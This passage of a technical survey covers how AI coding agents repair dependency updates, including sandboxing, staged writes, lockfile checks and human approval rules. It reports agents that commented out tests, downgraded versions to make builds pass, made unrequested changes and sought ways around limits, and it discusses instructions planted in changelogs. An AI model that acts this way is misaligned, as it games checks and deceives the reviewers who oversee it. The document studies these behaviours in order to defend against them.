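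Chen and colleagues address this by looking for the cause before the agent starts. Their tool, BBCFixer, runs the failing test under both library versions and records each call into the library. It looks for calls that return different values, giving priority to those made from the files in the error message, and takes the earliest of these as the likely cause. It then searches the differences between the two versions, which had a median length of 115,866 lines, and gives the agent only the parts that concern the function called. With this help, the average pass rate rose from 49.7% to 58.0% for qwen3-coder and from 60.0% to 67.3% for GLM-4.5-Air. The agent fixed the coffee-shop plugin in 26 steps.

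Selecting the evidence seems to matter more than supplying a lot of it. When Yang and colleagues gave agents the library's raw changelog or migration guide, Codex's pass rate fell from 87.4% to 73.7%, and Claude Code's fell from 81.1% to 57.9%. Their method first reduces this material to short rules, such as "replace `Before` with `BeforeEach`", and finds the places where each rule applies. With GPT-5.5, it reached 89.5%, which isn't significantly better than Codex without a changelog. The problem with their counts applies here too, but the drop with the raw documents is large and appeared with every model and tool they tried.

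Luo and colleagues took a simpler approach with DepUpgrader, a page of written instructions for the agent. The instructions tell it to:

- confirm the target version in the manifest and lockfile
- read the documentation for that version and write down each required change with its evidence
- search the whole repository for affected code, including aliases and wrappers
- make the smallest consistent set of edits
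- run the tests after the last edit, and search once more for old usages

With these instructions, Copilot CLI solved 115 of the 203 tasks instead of 100, and Codex solved 105 instead of 99. The gain for Codex is small enough to be luck. Luo and colleagues wrote the instructions after studying how agents had failed on these same tasks, so the gain may be smaller on new ones, but the instructions take little effort to try.

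### What passing tests show

In ordinary work there are no hidden tests. The agent has only the project's existing tests, which were mostly written to check the project's own logic.

A test can reveal a change in a dependency only if it runs code that uses the changed function and checks something that the change affects. Monce, Degueule and colleagues (2025), in *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots*, give an example from commons-text, a Java library. One of its functions splits a text into a list of words. Up to version 1.9 it returned an ordinary list, but version 1.10 returned one of fixed size. A test that splits "apple,banana" and checks for the two words passes with either version. But with version 1.10, the program crashes if another part of it adds a third word to the list.

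Hejderup and Gousios (2021), in *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, measured how common such gaps are. In 521 well-tested Java projects, the tests covered 58% of the calls to direct dependencies and 20% of the calls to transitive ones. Hejderup and Gousios then created 1,122,420 artificial updates, each containing a simple fault. According to Hejderup, in *Are Project Tests Enough for Automated Dependency Updates?*, the average test suite caught 47% of the faulty updates in direct dependencies and 35% of those in transitive dependencies, across 262 projects. (The coverage and detection figures for transitive dependencies must have different bases, because a test can't catch a fault in code that it never runs.)

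A short calculation shows what this means for a team. Let q be the share of updates that would break the program, and d the share of those that the tests catch. The share of broken updates among those that pass is then

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

If 5% of updates are bad (q) and the tests catch 47% of those (d), about 2.7% of the updates that pass are still broken. Passing the tests roughly halves the risk, which is useful but far from proof that an update is safe. Even if the tests caught 90% of bad updates, about one passing update in 200 would still be broken.

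The formula assumes that the tests run once on a finished change. An agent edits the code until the tests pass, and each failed attempt gives it another chance to produce a wrong repair that they miss. A pass is therefore weaker evidence that the repair is correct.

Hejderup and Gousios's faults were artificial, and real breaking changes might be easier or harder to catch. Newer studies have measured related things, but none of them replaces the 47%:

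- Monce and colleagues replaced whole library functions with ones that return an empty or default value. The projects' tests caught 89% of these 158 faults. However, the experiment included only functions that the tests already reached, and the faults were about as blatant as faults can be.
- Raj, Baudry and Costa (2026), in *BreakGuard*, had language models write new tests for every place where a Java program calls a given library. The best set-up caught 27 of 89 real breaking changes (30.3%), mostly crashes, at about $0.90 for each one caught. The projects' existing tests had caught all 89, because that was how the cases got into the dataset, so the result shows only how well generated tests might do in a project that has no suitable tests of its own.

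Monce and colleagues also propose a way to catch more faults with existing tests. Their prototype, Gilesi, records the values that pass between the program and the library while the tests run, then compares the records from before and after the update. It caught 96% of the same faults, including all those the tests caught. In the commons-text example, it would report that the type of list had changed, although every test passed. The report wouldn't show whether the change matters, but it would give the agent or the reviewer a specific place to look.

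A team can also take the simpler step of measuring whether its tests run the lines that call the updated package. If they don't, a pass is very little evidence that the update works. The same is true if the tests replace the package with a mock, a stand-in that returns fixed answers, because the mock won't change when the package does.

An agent that may edit tests can weaken them until they pass. Banning such edits would be simple, but it would make many correct repairs impossible. The js-wacz tests called `glob.sync` directly, so they had to change. In 142 of DepBench's 203 tasks, the maintainers had altered existing expectations, mocks or test data to fit the new version.

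Benchmarks avoid this problem because they already have a correct set of tests. Chen and colleagues' grader, for instance, discards the agent's changes to test files and applies the maintainers' changes instead. A team doing the upgrade for the first time has no such set, but it can require the agent to put test edits in a separate commit. It can also run the repaired code against the old tests and have a person look at every one that no longer passes. This would expose a deleted or weakened test, but it probably wouldn't have helped in the Gremlin case. The agents had preserved the old behaviour, so the old overflow test would probably still have passed. A reviewer would have needed to read TinkerPop's upgrade guide to see that anything was wrong.

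### Regenerating the lockfile

Project tests aren't designed to check the lockfile either. An update bot normally uses the package manager to generate the lockfile. An agent can do the same, but it can also edit the file directly, leave the old version in place, or refresh dozens of unrelated packages. Lockfiles often run to thousands of lines, and few reviewers read them closely.

A separate CI job can check the file instead:

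1. The job starts in a clean environment that the agent can't change, with the manifest and lockfile from the main branch.
2. It applies the pull request's change to the manifest, after checking that this contains only the intended update.
3. It runs the project's usual version of the package manager, with installation scripts turned off, to produce a new lockfile.
4. It compares this with the submitted lockfile, including package names, versions, download addresses and checksums.

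If the agent's lockfile matches the one the job generates, it contains what the package manager would have chosen. A difference can be harmless, because a new release of a transitive dependency may have come out between the two runs. Giving both runs the same cut-off date, which npm and uv both support, avoids most of these false alarms. Alternatively, the job can discard the agent's lockfile and commit its own, which is a staged write and makes the comparison unnecessary.

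Some package managers have a quicker but weaker check. The command `npm ci` refuses to install anything if the manifest and lockfile disagree, but it doesn't recompute where each package should come from. Someone who changes both a package's address and its checksum in the lockfile may therefore get a different package installed.

The comparison also catches an agent that "repairs" an update by undoing it. The 154 DepBench runs without an effective upgrade suggest that this happens often enough to need a check. DepUpgrader has the agent confirm the installed version, which helps but relies on the agent. Chen and colleagues' grader checks the version separately and rejects any run that has downgraded, removed or replaced the dependency. A team can copy that rule directly. Neither check can show that the new version is free of malicious code, since a malicious release can produce a correct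 lockfile.

### How Spotify and Elastic check repairs

Spotify's agent usually works with nobody watching. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes three ways it can fail. It may produce no pull request, which is a minor annoyance, or one that fails CI, which wastes an engineer's time. The most serious failure is a pull request that passes CI but is wrong, because reviewers have trouble spotting such errors among changes to thousands of components.

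Spotify's first defence was a set of ordinary programs, called verifiers, that format, build and test the code. Each verifier activates when it detects a particular kind of project. The Maven verifier, for example, looks for a `pom.xml` file in the main folder. The agent runs them all through a single tool, so it doesn't need to know which build system the project uses. The verifiers also cut long logs down to the most relevant errors, which leaves more of the model's limited context window for the repair. When the agent tries to finish, its software runs all the relevant verifiers again and doesn't open a pull request if any of them fails.

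Some agents passed these checks but also made changes nobody had asked for, such as refactoring code or disabling unreliable tests. Spotify therefore added a judge, a language model that ran after all the verifiers had passed and checked the diff (the list of changed lines) against the original prompt to see whether the change stayed within the request. Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent corrected itself in half of the vetoed sessions.

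These figures don't show how good the judge was. Spotify had not yet evaluated it, and an agent's recovery after a veto doesn't prove that the veto was right, since the agent can also get past a mistaken veto by removing a useful change.

Spotify later removed the judge. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports a talk in which Spotify's Jo Kelly-Fenton and Aleksandar Mitic said that the judge was too rigid and blocked valid changes, and that as the models improved, the team found verification steps in the prompt sufficient. The article is a second-hand account and gives no error rates from before or after the removal, so the claim that prompts are sufficient rests on the speakers' judgement. Builds are still compulsory. The agent now pushes its branch to GitHub, a separate service runs the project's CI, and the pull request opens only if everything passes.

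According to the same talk, early versions of the agent had commented out failing tests and downgraded Java to make builds pass. A verifier that only runs the tests will accept a project with fewer tests. An ordinary program could catch the crudest workarounds by comparing the number of tests and the Java version before and after the change. Unlike a model acting as judge, it would give the same result every time.

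Elastic, which makes search software, starts its agent later in the process. Elastic's *CI/CD pipelines with agentic AI* describes a large repository with about 500 actively updated dependencies. Renovate opens the pull requests and merges them automatically if the tests pass. If a build fails, an extra CI step starts Claude Code and gives it the log. The agent reruns only the build tasks that failed, since a full build takes much longer, until they succeed or it gives up. If they succeed, it commits the repair to Renovate's branch, and the whole pipeline runs again. That second run is important because the label that marks a fix as successful depends on a line the agent writes in its own log.

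At Elastic, the Renovate bot kept updating its branches whenever the main code changed, which cancelled the agent's long test runs. The script now adds a label that stops Renovate from updating the branch. Auto-merge was a more serious problem, because a successful repair would have made the build pass and the platform would then have merged the agent's work without human review. The script therefore turns auto-merge off before the agent starts, and aborts if it can't.

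In its first month, the agent covered 45% of the dependencies and fixed 24 broken pull requests. Elastic's own team estimates that this saved 20 days of development work. The team doesn't say how many repairs the agent attempted, so there is no success rate to compare with DepBench.

Elastic also found that Claude tended to fix a broken update by removing it. Elastic added a line to the prompt that forbids downgrades and tells the agent that failing is better. A separate check of the installed version would enforce the ban more reliably.

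## Limiting what the agent can read, write and run

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, and is a well-documented attempt to enforce an agent's limits outside its prompt. A team writes a file with settings at the top and the agent's task in ordinary language below, and a compiler turns the file into a normal Actions workflow.

In an ordinary GitHub Actions job, every program can read the same files and credentials and connect to any server. This is convenient for a fixed script, because its authors know what it will do. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that agents will try to read and change things they shouldn't, and will misuse permitted channels. The design therefore keeps secrets and write permission away from the agent.

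### One run, from trigger to pull request

Suppose a team has an agent that runs every night to update dependencies, such as glob in js-wacz. A run would go like this:

1. The schedule starts the workflow. The agent's job receives a token that can only read the repository.
2. The job starts the agent in a container. The agent can use the compilers and tools on the host machine, but it sees the machine's files as read-only, and empty folders hide the paths it doesn't need.
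3. A firewall blocks connections to any domain that isn't on the workflow's list. A separate proxy adds the model provider's key to the agent's requests, and a separate gateway holds the token for reading GitHub, so the agent uses both credentials without seeing them.
4. The agent edits the files, runs the tests and commits the result to its own copy of the code.
5. The agent calls a tool to request a pull request. The tool only records the request, so nothing on GitHub changes yet.
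6. After the agent exits, ordinary programs check that the workflow permits this kind of request and remove any secrets or unapproved links. If the team has enabled threat detection, an AI scan also looks for planted instructions, leaked secrets and malicious patches.
7. A separate job with write permission fetches the latest main code, applies the agent's commits to a new branch as a patch, and opens the pull request.

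In a staged write, the agent produces a patch and a separate job applies it. Hostile text that misleads the agent can affect the patch but not how the job handles it. If the patch conflicts with newer changes to the main code, the job applies it to the older version the agent worked from and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve.

GitHub warns that pull requests created with the standard Actions token don't start CI, a precaution against workflows triggering each other endlessly. A team that overlooks this will get dependency updates that CI has never tested. An additional token with write access to the repository's contents solves this, and it belongs in the writing job rather than the agent's.

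If threat detection blocks a request, someone with admin or maintain access can override the block by replaying the request later as though the run had succeeded. This is useful after a false alarm, but the person replaying it should read the patch first.

### What the settings control

GitHub's *Safe Outputs* and GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describe the settings for what an agent may request. These are the main ones for pull requests:

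| Setting | What it does | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Sets what the agent's own job can do | Read-only |
| Maximum per run | Limits how many pull requests the agent can open | 1 |
| Draft | Opens each pull request as a draft | On |
| Title prefix and labels | Marks new pull requests, or restricts which existing ones the agent can push to | None |
| Patch size | Refuses larger patches | 4,096 KB |
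| Patch files | Refuses patches that touch more files | 100 |
| Excluded files | Removes these files from the patch | None |
| Allowed files | Refuses a patch that touches any other file | Off |
| Protected files | Refuses a patch that touches sensitive files | On |

The agent can't override the draft setting. The required title prefix and labels are most useful for an agent that repairs an update bot's branches. Without them, an agent that is allowed to push to any pull request could also change a colleague's unfinished work. The compiler warns about a workflow that permits this.

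The default size limit of 4,096 KB will stop an agent from committing a huge generated file, but it still allows changes too large to review. At 40 characters a line, 4,096 KB is about 100,000 lines. An earlier version of the documentation gave a default of 1,024 KB, which is also far more than anyone would review. A team that wants small changes has to set a lower limit.

Excluding a file is different from protecting it. The tool silently removes an excluded file from the patch and lets the rest through. This is useful for a lockfile that another job will regenerate, but if the repair needs the excluded file, the pull request won't match the code that the agent tested.

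By default, a request to change protected files fails. If a team chooses the "fallback to issue" option, the tool instead opens an issue with a warning and a link, and a person can review the change and create the pull request from there.

### Automatic merging

A staged write doesn't guarantee that a person will look at the change. According to GitHub, a workflow can permit requests to merge pull requests automatically. This operation is still experimental and is limited by default to one merge per run. GitHub's *Add gated merge-pull-request safe-output with policy-driven merge enforcement* (2026), a proposal that Copilot wrote, makes merging conditional on reviews, CI, branch, labels and the files changed. If a repository requires no human review, a pull request could presumably meet all those conditions without a person seeing it.

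An older version of GitHub's *Security Best Practices* stated that GitHub Actions "cannot approve or merge PRs". A team that relied on this should recheck its settings. A workflow that lets the agent submit reviews also lets it submit approvals, unless the team restricts the review types. GitHub recommends allowing only comments.

A dependency agent doesn't need to be able to merge or review changes. GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* explains that the runtime blocks any operation the workflow hasn't declared, so the team can leave both out of the declaration. The team can also make the job that writes changes wait for a named person's approval, or rely on the platform's approval rules before the merge.

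### Files that need stronger protection

If an agent makes a mistake in ordinary source code, the tests and the reviewer have a chance to catch it. A change to the files that control those checks can remove that chance:

- The pipeline definition determines which checks run and which credentials they receive. An edit could drop a check or give a secret to a new command.
- The test configuration can leave out a folder of tests or lower a threshold, so that a broken update passes.
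- Ownership rules, which GitHub keeps in a file called `CODEOWNERS`, determine who must approve changes to particular files. Deleting a line can remove a required reviewer.
- The agent reads its own instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, at the start of each run. A harmful instruction planted there would affect every later run.

GitHub's default protection covers `CODEOWNERS`, the agent's instruction files and all top-level folders whose names begin with a dot, including `.github`, which holds the pipeline. It also covers the README and the changelog, since agents often read them for background. Protecting `.github` is particularly important for the agent's own task description, because edits to it take effect on the next run, while edits to the settings take effect only after someone recompiles the workflow.

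Update bots can also interfere with the components that run the agent. Dependabot treats them as ordinary dependencies and proposes newer versions. GitHub tells users not to merge the resulting pull requests, because the components have to match the compiler, and recommends a rule that makes Dependabot ignore these components. A team that auto-merges routine updates would need that rule from the start.

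The default list omits common test configuration files such as `jest.config.js` and `pytest.ini`. It also omits `.npmrc`, which can set the registry npm uses, and Rust's manifest, `Cargo.toml`. A list of allowed files is safer because it blocks everything the team hasn't named.

### Letting the agent edit a manifest

The default protection covers the manifests and lockfiles of npm, Go, Ruby, Maven and most other common package managers. A dependency agent has to edit these files, so its pull requests would fail under the default settings.

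These rules can easily conflict, as they do in a workflow from GitHub's own repository for the agent firewall. The workflow, *Dependency Security Monitor*, lets its agent change only `package.json` and `package-lock.json`, npm's manifest and lockfile. Both files are also on the protected list, and the workflow sends changes to protected files to an issue. If the tool works as documented, every update from this agent will arrive as an issue, although the prompt asks for a pull request. This may be deliberate, since a security tool has good reason to be cautious about its dependencies.

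The crudest solution is to turn off file protection, which is reasonable only with a tight list of allowed files. It is better to exempt the manifest by name and keep every other file protected.

A team can also let an update bot change the manifest and lockfile, and let the agent push only code repairs to the bot's branch. GitLab and Elastic divide the work roughly this way. Protecting the manifest would enforce Elastic's ban on downgrades without relying on the prompt, because the agent couldn't downgrade the package there. But the agent also couldn't add or update a second package, which some migrations require.

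Exempting a manifest can give the agent more authority than intended. npm's `package.json` also contains the commands that build and test the project. Python's `pyproject.toml` can contain test settings, and a Gradle build file is a program. GitHub's rules apply to whole files, so they can't permit a new version number while refusing a new test command. A separate check has to compare the old and new manifests and accept only changes to dependency versions.

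### Hostile text

An agent that updates dependencies has to read release notes, changelogs and issue threads to find out what has changed, and strangers can plant instructions in any of them. The model receives this material in the same stream of text as the team's instructions.

One defence is to filter what the agent sees. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that ranks each item by its author and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it. A merged commit ranks highest, and a comment from an unknown user ranks much lower. The filter removes anything ranked below a chosen level before the agent can read it. By default, GitHub admits only content from a public repository's owners, members and collaborators.

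This filter is probably less useful for dependency updates than for sorting issues. A changelog often comes inside the package, so the agent reads it from disk rather than through the gateway. Dependabot also copies release notes into its pull requests, where they appear under the bot's name and may pass a filter that trusts the bot. The threat detection scan may catch some planted instructions, but it relies on an AI system that could also be misled.

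A team should therefore assume that hostile text will sometimes mislead the agent. The agent could then write a bad patch or a misleading description, but it couldn't push to the main code, read a secret that its job doesn't have, or contact a server that the firewall blocks. The checks on its requests block some less obvious attacks by replacing links to unlisted domains with "(redacted)", removing hidden comments, and disabling most mentions of people outside the project. The team should also restrict which labels the agent can add, because a label can start another workflow.

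Some agents need even less authority. Elastic's *Dependency Review* describes an agent that starts when Dependabot, Renovate or Updatecli opens or updates a pull request. The agent reads the changelog, checks how the project uses the package and posts its analysis as a comment, sometimes with a label. If a hostile changelog misleads it, the direct result is a wrong comment. That does little harm if a reviewer checks the comment, but more if the team merges whatever the agent calls safe.

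### Hostile code

Installing a package can run code. An npm package can include a script that runs during installation, and some Python packages run build code at that stage. This code has the same access as the job that installs the package. A waiting period before adopting new releases reduces the risk, but other defences have to limit what a malicious release can do.

The most important limit is to keep secrets out of the job. GitHub lists the places where an agent with command-line access could look for them, including configuration files, SSH keys, information about running processes, and workflow logs. An install script can look in the same places. Keeping the model key in the proxy and the GitHub token in the gateway leaves much less for either to find.

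According to GitHub, the agent's job can have the `id-token: write` permission, even though its other permissions are normally read-only. This permission doesn't allow changes to the repository, but it lets the job request a short-lived token for signing in to a cloud provider such as AWS. The provider's settings determine what the job can do there. A dependency agent doesn't need this permission, and the compiler only prints a reminder about it, so it should be checked separately.

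The team can also turn off install scripts. In npm, `--ignore-scripts` does this, and for Python, pip's `--only-binary :all:` refuses packages that would have to be built during installation. Some packages, especially ones with compiled parts, won't work without their scripts, so the team may have to make exceptions for a few that it has checked.

This option removes only the easiest route for an attack. The project's tests load the new version's code, so malicious code in the release can still run when the agent runs the tests. The build and the tests therefore need the same isolation as the installation.

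Packages should also be installed in a separate job from the one that writes to the repository. GitHub's writing job applies a patch with Git and doesn't need to install the project's packages, so their code shouldn't have access to the job's token. But CI installs and runs the new version again after the pull request opens. If the branch is in the same repository, that CI job can normally use any secrets its workflow names. Isolating the agent achieves little if the test job has a deployment key, so updates should first go through a test job without secrets.

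Network limits make it harder for an attacker to send out stolen data or download another program. GitHub's *Network Permissions* lets a team list individual domains or use a shorthand such as `node`, which allows access to the JavaScript package registries. Listing a domain also allows its subdomains. A narrower list leaves fewer places to send data, and a JavaScript project doesn't need access to the Python registry.

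A firewall rule based on domains can't allow downloads from a site while blocking uploads to it. GitHub offers an optional setting that decrypts web traffic so the firewall can check the full address. This is more precise, but the firewall can then read everything the agent sends and receives.

A stricter arrangement would download the packages first, with install scripts turned off, and then start the agent without outside network access. According to GitHub's *Network Configuration Guide*, the agent can still reach its model under this setting. The agent could edit the code and run many test suites offline, but it couldn't look up documentation, so the preparation step would also have to fetch the migration guide. If the agent needed another package, it would have to stop and report this.

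### A configuration for a dependency agent

For a small JavaScript project like js-wacz, the limits might look like this in plain terms:

| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Schedule | Once a night |
| Credentials | Read-only access to this repository, with no secrets or cloud sign-in |
| Files it may change | The program's source, its tests and `package.json` |
| Manifest changes | Dependency versions only, checked by a separate job |
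| Lockfile | Removed from the agent's patch and regenerated by a separate job |
| Size of the change | At most 20 files and 100 KB |
| Network | The npm registry only |
| Installation | Install scripts turned off |
| Pull requests | One draft per run, with the title prefix "[deps]" and the label "dependencies" |
| Time | 60 minutes |
| Cost | A limit on model turns, and a monthly cap on an API key that only this project uses |
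| Refused or failed runs | Reported in an issue |

The numbers are starting points. GitHub's firewall project gives its agent 10 minutes, but that agent handles small updates and doesn't migrate code. In Luo and colleagues' benchmark, some agents ran out of time even with 60 minutes. Removing the lockfile from the patch makes a low size limit practical, because a lockfile can be far larger than the repair.

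The agent in the firewall project may apply only patch-level updates, but this rule is in its prompt, and its file settings would also allow a major version. A team that wants to enforce such a rule should have a program choose the version, or check the version in the job that compares the manifests.

Some cost limits are set outside the workflow. GitHub says each trigger produces one run, with no automatic retries, so the bill depends largely on the schedule. Users can limit the number of turns Claude takes, but they set overall spending caps with the model provider. GitHub Actions charges are separate and have their own limit.

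### What tight limits cost

Spotify divided the work similarly, for a somewhat different reason. Its *Background Coding Agents* describes an agent that could read the relevant code, edit files and run the verifiers, while the surrounding software pushed the code and exchanged messages with users on Slack. Spotify expected an agent with fewer options to be more predictable, and treated security as an additional benefit. By the 2026 talk that InfoQ reported, the agent was pushing its own branch. This is simpler, but the agent's environment then needs write access to the repository, and branch rules have to protect the main branch.

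Tight limits can make the agent fail more often. A sample log in GitHub's guide shows the firewall blocking three requests to the npm registry and two to PyPI. An agent blocked this way can't install the new version of a dependency. GitLab's service account has a similar problem in projects whose pipelines push container images. GitHub acknowledges a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility" for agents without secrets, and gives the agent read-only access to the host's tools partly to reduce this trade-off.

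None of these sources measures the extra failures, and nobody seems to have published a test of the same agent on the same updates with and without such limits. Indirect evidence suggests that some limits do more harm than others. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, raw changelogs and migration guides lowered the agents' pass rates, so losing open access to the web may do less harm than expected. Byam's poor results with a single pass suggest that preventing an agent from rebuilding the project after a repair would do more harm. But these experiments used different models and tasks, and neither was designed to test security limits.

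The usual reply is that a failed run costs less than an unauthorised change. This can be put as a simple condition. Let f be the increase in the chance that a run fails and c the cost of a failure. Let u be the reduction in the chance of an unauthorised change and C the cost of such a change. The limits are worth having if

u · C > f · c

Suppose the limits make 10 more runs in every 100 fail, and each failure costs $100 of an engineer's time. Over 10,000 runs, the extra failures cost $100,000. The limits save money overall if they prevent a single incident that costs more than that. These figures are illustrative, and u is very hard to estimate. But the reply is persuasive for a routine update, because a failed run leaves the project on a version that already works, while a leaked credential or deleted data can cost far more than an hour of work.

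The reply is weaker for an urgent security fix, because a failed run leaves the vulnerability open. It also depends on the agent stopping when it reaches a limit. GitHub warns that agents "have a surprisingly deep toolbox of tricks" for finishing their tasks, so an agent may look for a way around the limit instead. People can also respond badly to a failed run by granting a broad, lasting permission, as in GitLab's workaround.

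It helps to make failure easy to report. GitHub's tool lets the agent report that it lacks a tool or some data, or that no change is needed. By default, GitHub's tool also opens an issue when a run fails. A team can begin in a preview mode, which GitHub calls "staged mode", that shows the agent's requests without carrying them out. After a few updates, the firewall's log will show which domains the agent tried to reach, and the team can allow the ones the updates needed.

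## Human approval before merge and deployment

A staged write stops an agent from changing the main code on its own, and most teams have a person decide whether to merge its pull request. This protects them only if the platform enforces the approval and the reviewer is likely to notice faults. Teams can enforce approval mostly through platform settings, but the evidence on whether reviewers notice faults is less encouraging.

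### The rules that enforce an approval

On GitHub, a team can protect its main branch with rules, and the platform refuses any change that breaks them. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, one rule requires a set number of approving reviews from people with write access, so changes can reach the branch only through an approved pull request. Without this rule, an agent with write access could push directly to the branch.

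Suppose an agent has repaired the glob update in js-wacz and a maintainer has approved the pull request. If the agent then pushes another commit, the approved pull request contains code that nobody has read. This can happen by accident if the agent is still responding to a failed test while the maintainer is reading. The Open Source Security Foundation's recommendation *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker could also deliberately time a change to follow the approval.

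GitHub can cancel an approval when the changes in a pull request no longer match what the reviewer saw. A milder rule keeps old approvals but requires someone other than the last person who pushed to approve the latest version. GitHub considers cancelling approvals safer for teams worried about people slipping code into approved pull requests. However, cancelling approvals creates extra work with dependency updates, because merging one update can alter the changes in another that touches the same lockfile, which the reviewer then has to approve again.

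A required approval can come from anyone with write access, including someone who has never worked on the affected code. A team can limit who may approve by requiring approval from the owners listed in `CODEOWNERS`. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that one owner's approval is enough, even if the file lists several. GitHub reads the file from the branch that the pull request would change, so a pull request can't remove its own reviewer. Once merged, an edit to `CODEOWNERS` applies to every later pull request, so the file needs an owner too.

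Mistakes in a CODEOWNERS file are easy to miss. GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if the person named lacks write access. It also doesn't request reviews from owners while a pull request is a draft, and GitHub's agents open their pull requests as drafts.

Required checks, such as CI tests, have similar gaps. A skipped check counts as a pass. Any person or program with write access can also set a check's status, so an agent with that access could mark its own tests as passed. The team can prevent this by naming the app that must report the result.

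By default, these rules do not apply to administrators or to agents running with an administrator's credentials. The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* forbid bypassing required pull requests. They also require an approval, passing checks and the cancelling of old approvals, but leave code-owner review optional.

### When the approver started the agent

GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. This enforces separation of duties, the principle that the person who makes a change shouldn't also authorise it. Agents can defeat the rule because the account that opens a pull request may not belong to the person who asked for the change.

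If an agent works under a developer's account, GitHub treats the developer as the author, and somebody else has to approve the change. If the agent has its own machine account, GitHub treats that account as the author, so the developer who wrote the prompt can approve the result without involving a second person. Requiring a different person to approve the latest push doesn't help, since the agent made that push. Machine accounts are otherwise good practice, because they let a team limit and trace what an agent does.

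When someone asks Copilot to open a pull request, GitHub doesn't count that person's approval towards the required number. With other agents, a team may have to enforce this rule itself, either by requiring two approvals or by adding a check that compares the person who started the run with the people who approved the result. A project with a single maintainer can't have different people request and approve a change.

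GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that Copilot's approval can count towards a pull request's required approvals. The feature is off by default. Administrators can restrict it to certain file paths, and new commits cancel Copilot's approval as they would a person's. The announcement doesn't state whether Copilot can approve a pull request written by its own coding agent, so a team that uses both should test this first. A written policy that requires "one approval" should now specify whether it must come from a person.

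At Vercel, a company that hosts websites, an agent approves many pull requests without a person. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) argue in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that compliance frameworks don't specifically require manual peer review. In their view, a company needs a consistent process that authorises, documents, tests and approves each change and leaves a record. Taylor is Vercel's head of governance, risk and compliance. The company reports that it remained compliant with SOC 2, an audit standard for companies that handle customers' data.

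This is one company's interpretation of its own obligations. The article doesn't discuss PCI DSS, the security standard for payment cards, or SLSA, a framework for protecting the software build process. A team bound by any of these should check the standard's text with its auditor before an agent's approval replaces a person's.

### Approval before deployment

In some projects, every merge to the main branch starts a deployment, so a maintainer who approves a version bump on Friday evening also sends it to production, perhaps without thinking about the timing. With auto-merge, no one chooses when the deployment happens.

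GitHub lets a team require separate approval for deployment. The team defines an environment, such as production, with its own rules and secrets. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, the team can name up to six people or groups as reviewers, and a deployment job can't run or read the environment's secrets until one of them approves it. The reviewer should check that the timing is sensible, that somebody will be watching the deployment, and that the team can restore the old version, but doesn't need to read all the code again.

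This gate also lets reviewers approve deployments they started themselves, unless the team turns on an option GitHub added to block this (GitHub, *Actions*, 2023). The block applies only to whoever started the deployment, so if an agent's merge started it, the developer behind the agent can probably still approve it.

The team should also restrict which branches can deploy. Otherwise, a job on an agent's unmerged branch could request a production deployment, and a hurried reviewer might approve it. Administrators can bypass this gate too unless the team forbids it.

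Small companies may not be able to require approval for deployments in GitHub. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, the Free, Pro and Team plans offer required reviewers only for public repositories. A company with private code on one of those plans needs a deployment tool with its own approval step.

### What happens to review when agents write more code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

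| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that people do a fairly fixed amount of careful review, and that extra pull requests mostly get a quick approval. However, an approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a good change may not need one.

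Two measures showed no severe decline in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, and within two weeks of merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. However, He and colleagues caution that a growing volume of pull requests dilutes the share of reverts, and that neither measure captures undiscovered defects, incidents or code that becomes harder to maintain. The measures would probably reveal a severe decline but might well miss a moderate one.

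Studies of open-source projects compare agents' pull requests with people's more directly. An early study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025), examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code between February and April 2025. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of similar human pull requests. Of the merged agent pull requests, 54.9% needed no revision, close to the 58.5% for human ones. The agents studied are now well over a year old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

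Acceptance rates are a poor measure of quality. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports rates in 2025 data from 55.0% for Copilot to 85.8% for Codex, with humans at 82.6%. But some of the rejected pull requests were only experiments, and Devin, another coding agent, closes its own after a period of inactivity. Of the 654 rejections the researchers read, 67.9% came with no explanation. A team that wants to improve its agent should ask reviewers for at least a short reason.

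Outcomes after the merge are more informative. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that repaired a fault introduced by an earlier one. Over the same period, 3.68% of merged agent changes needed such a fix within 30 days, against 2.34% of human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes arrived within the first week, and 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the agent that made the original change.

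By contrast, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) found in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* that agents' changes were about as likely as humans' to introduce bugs, or less likely. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones in Python projects, and most of the differences in bug frequency weren't statistically significant.

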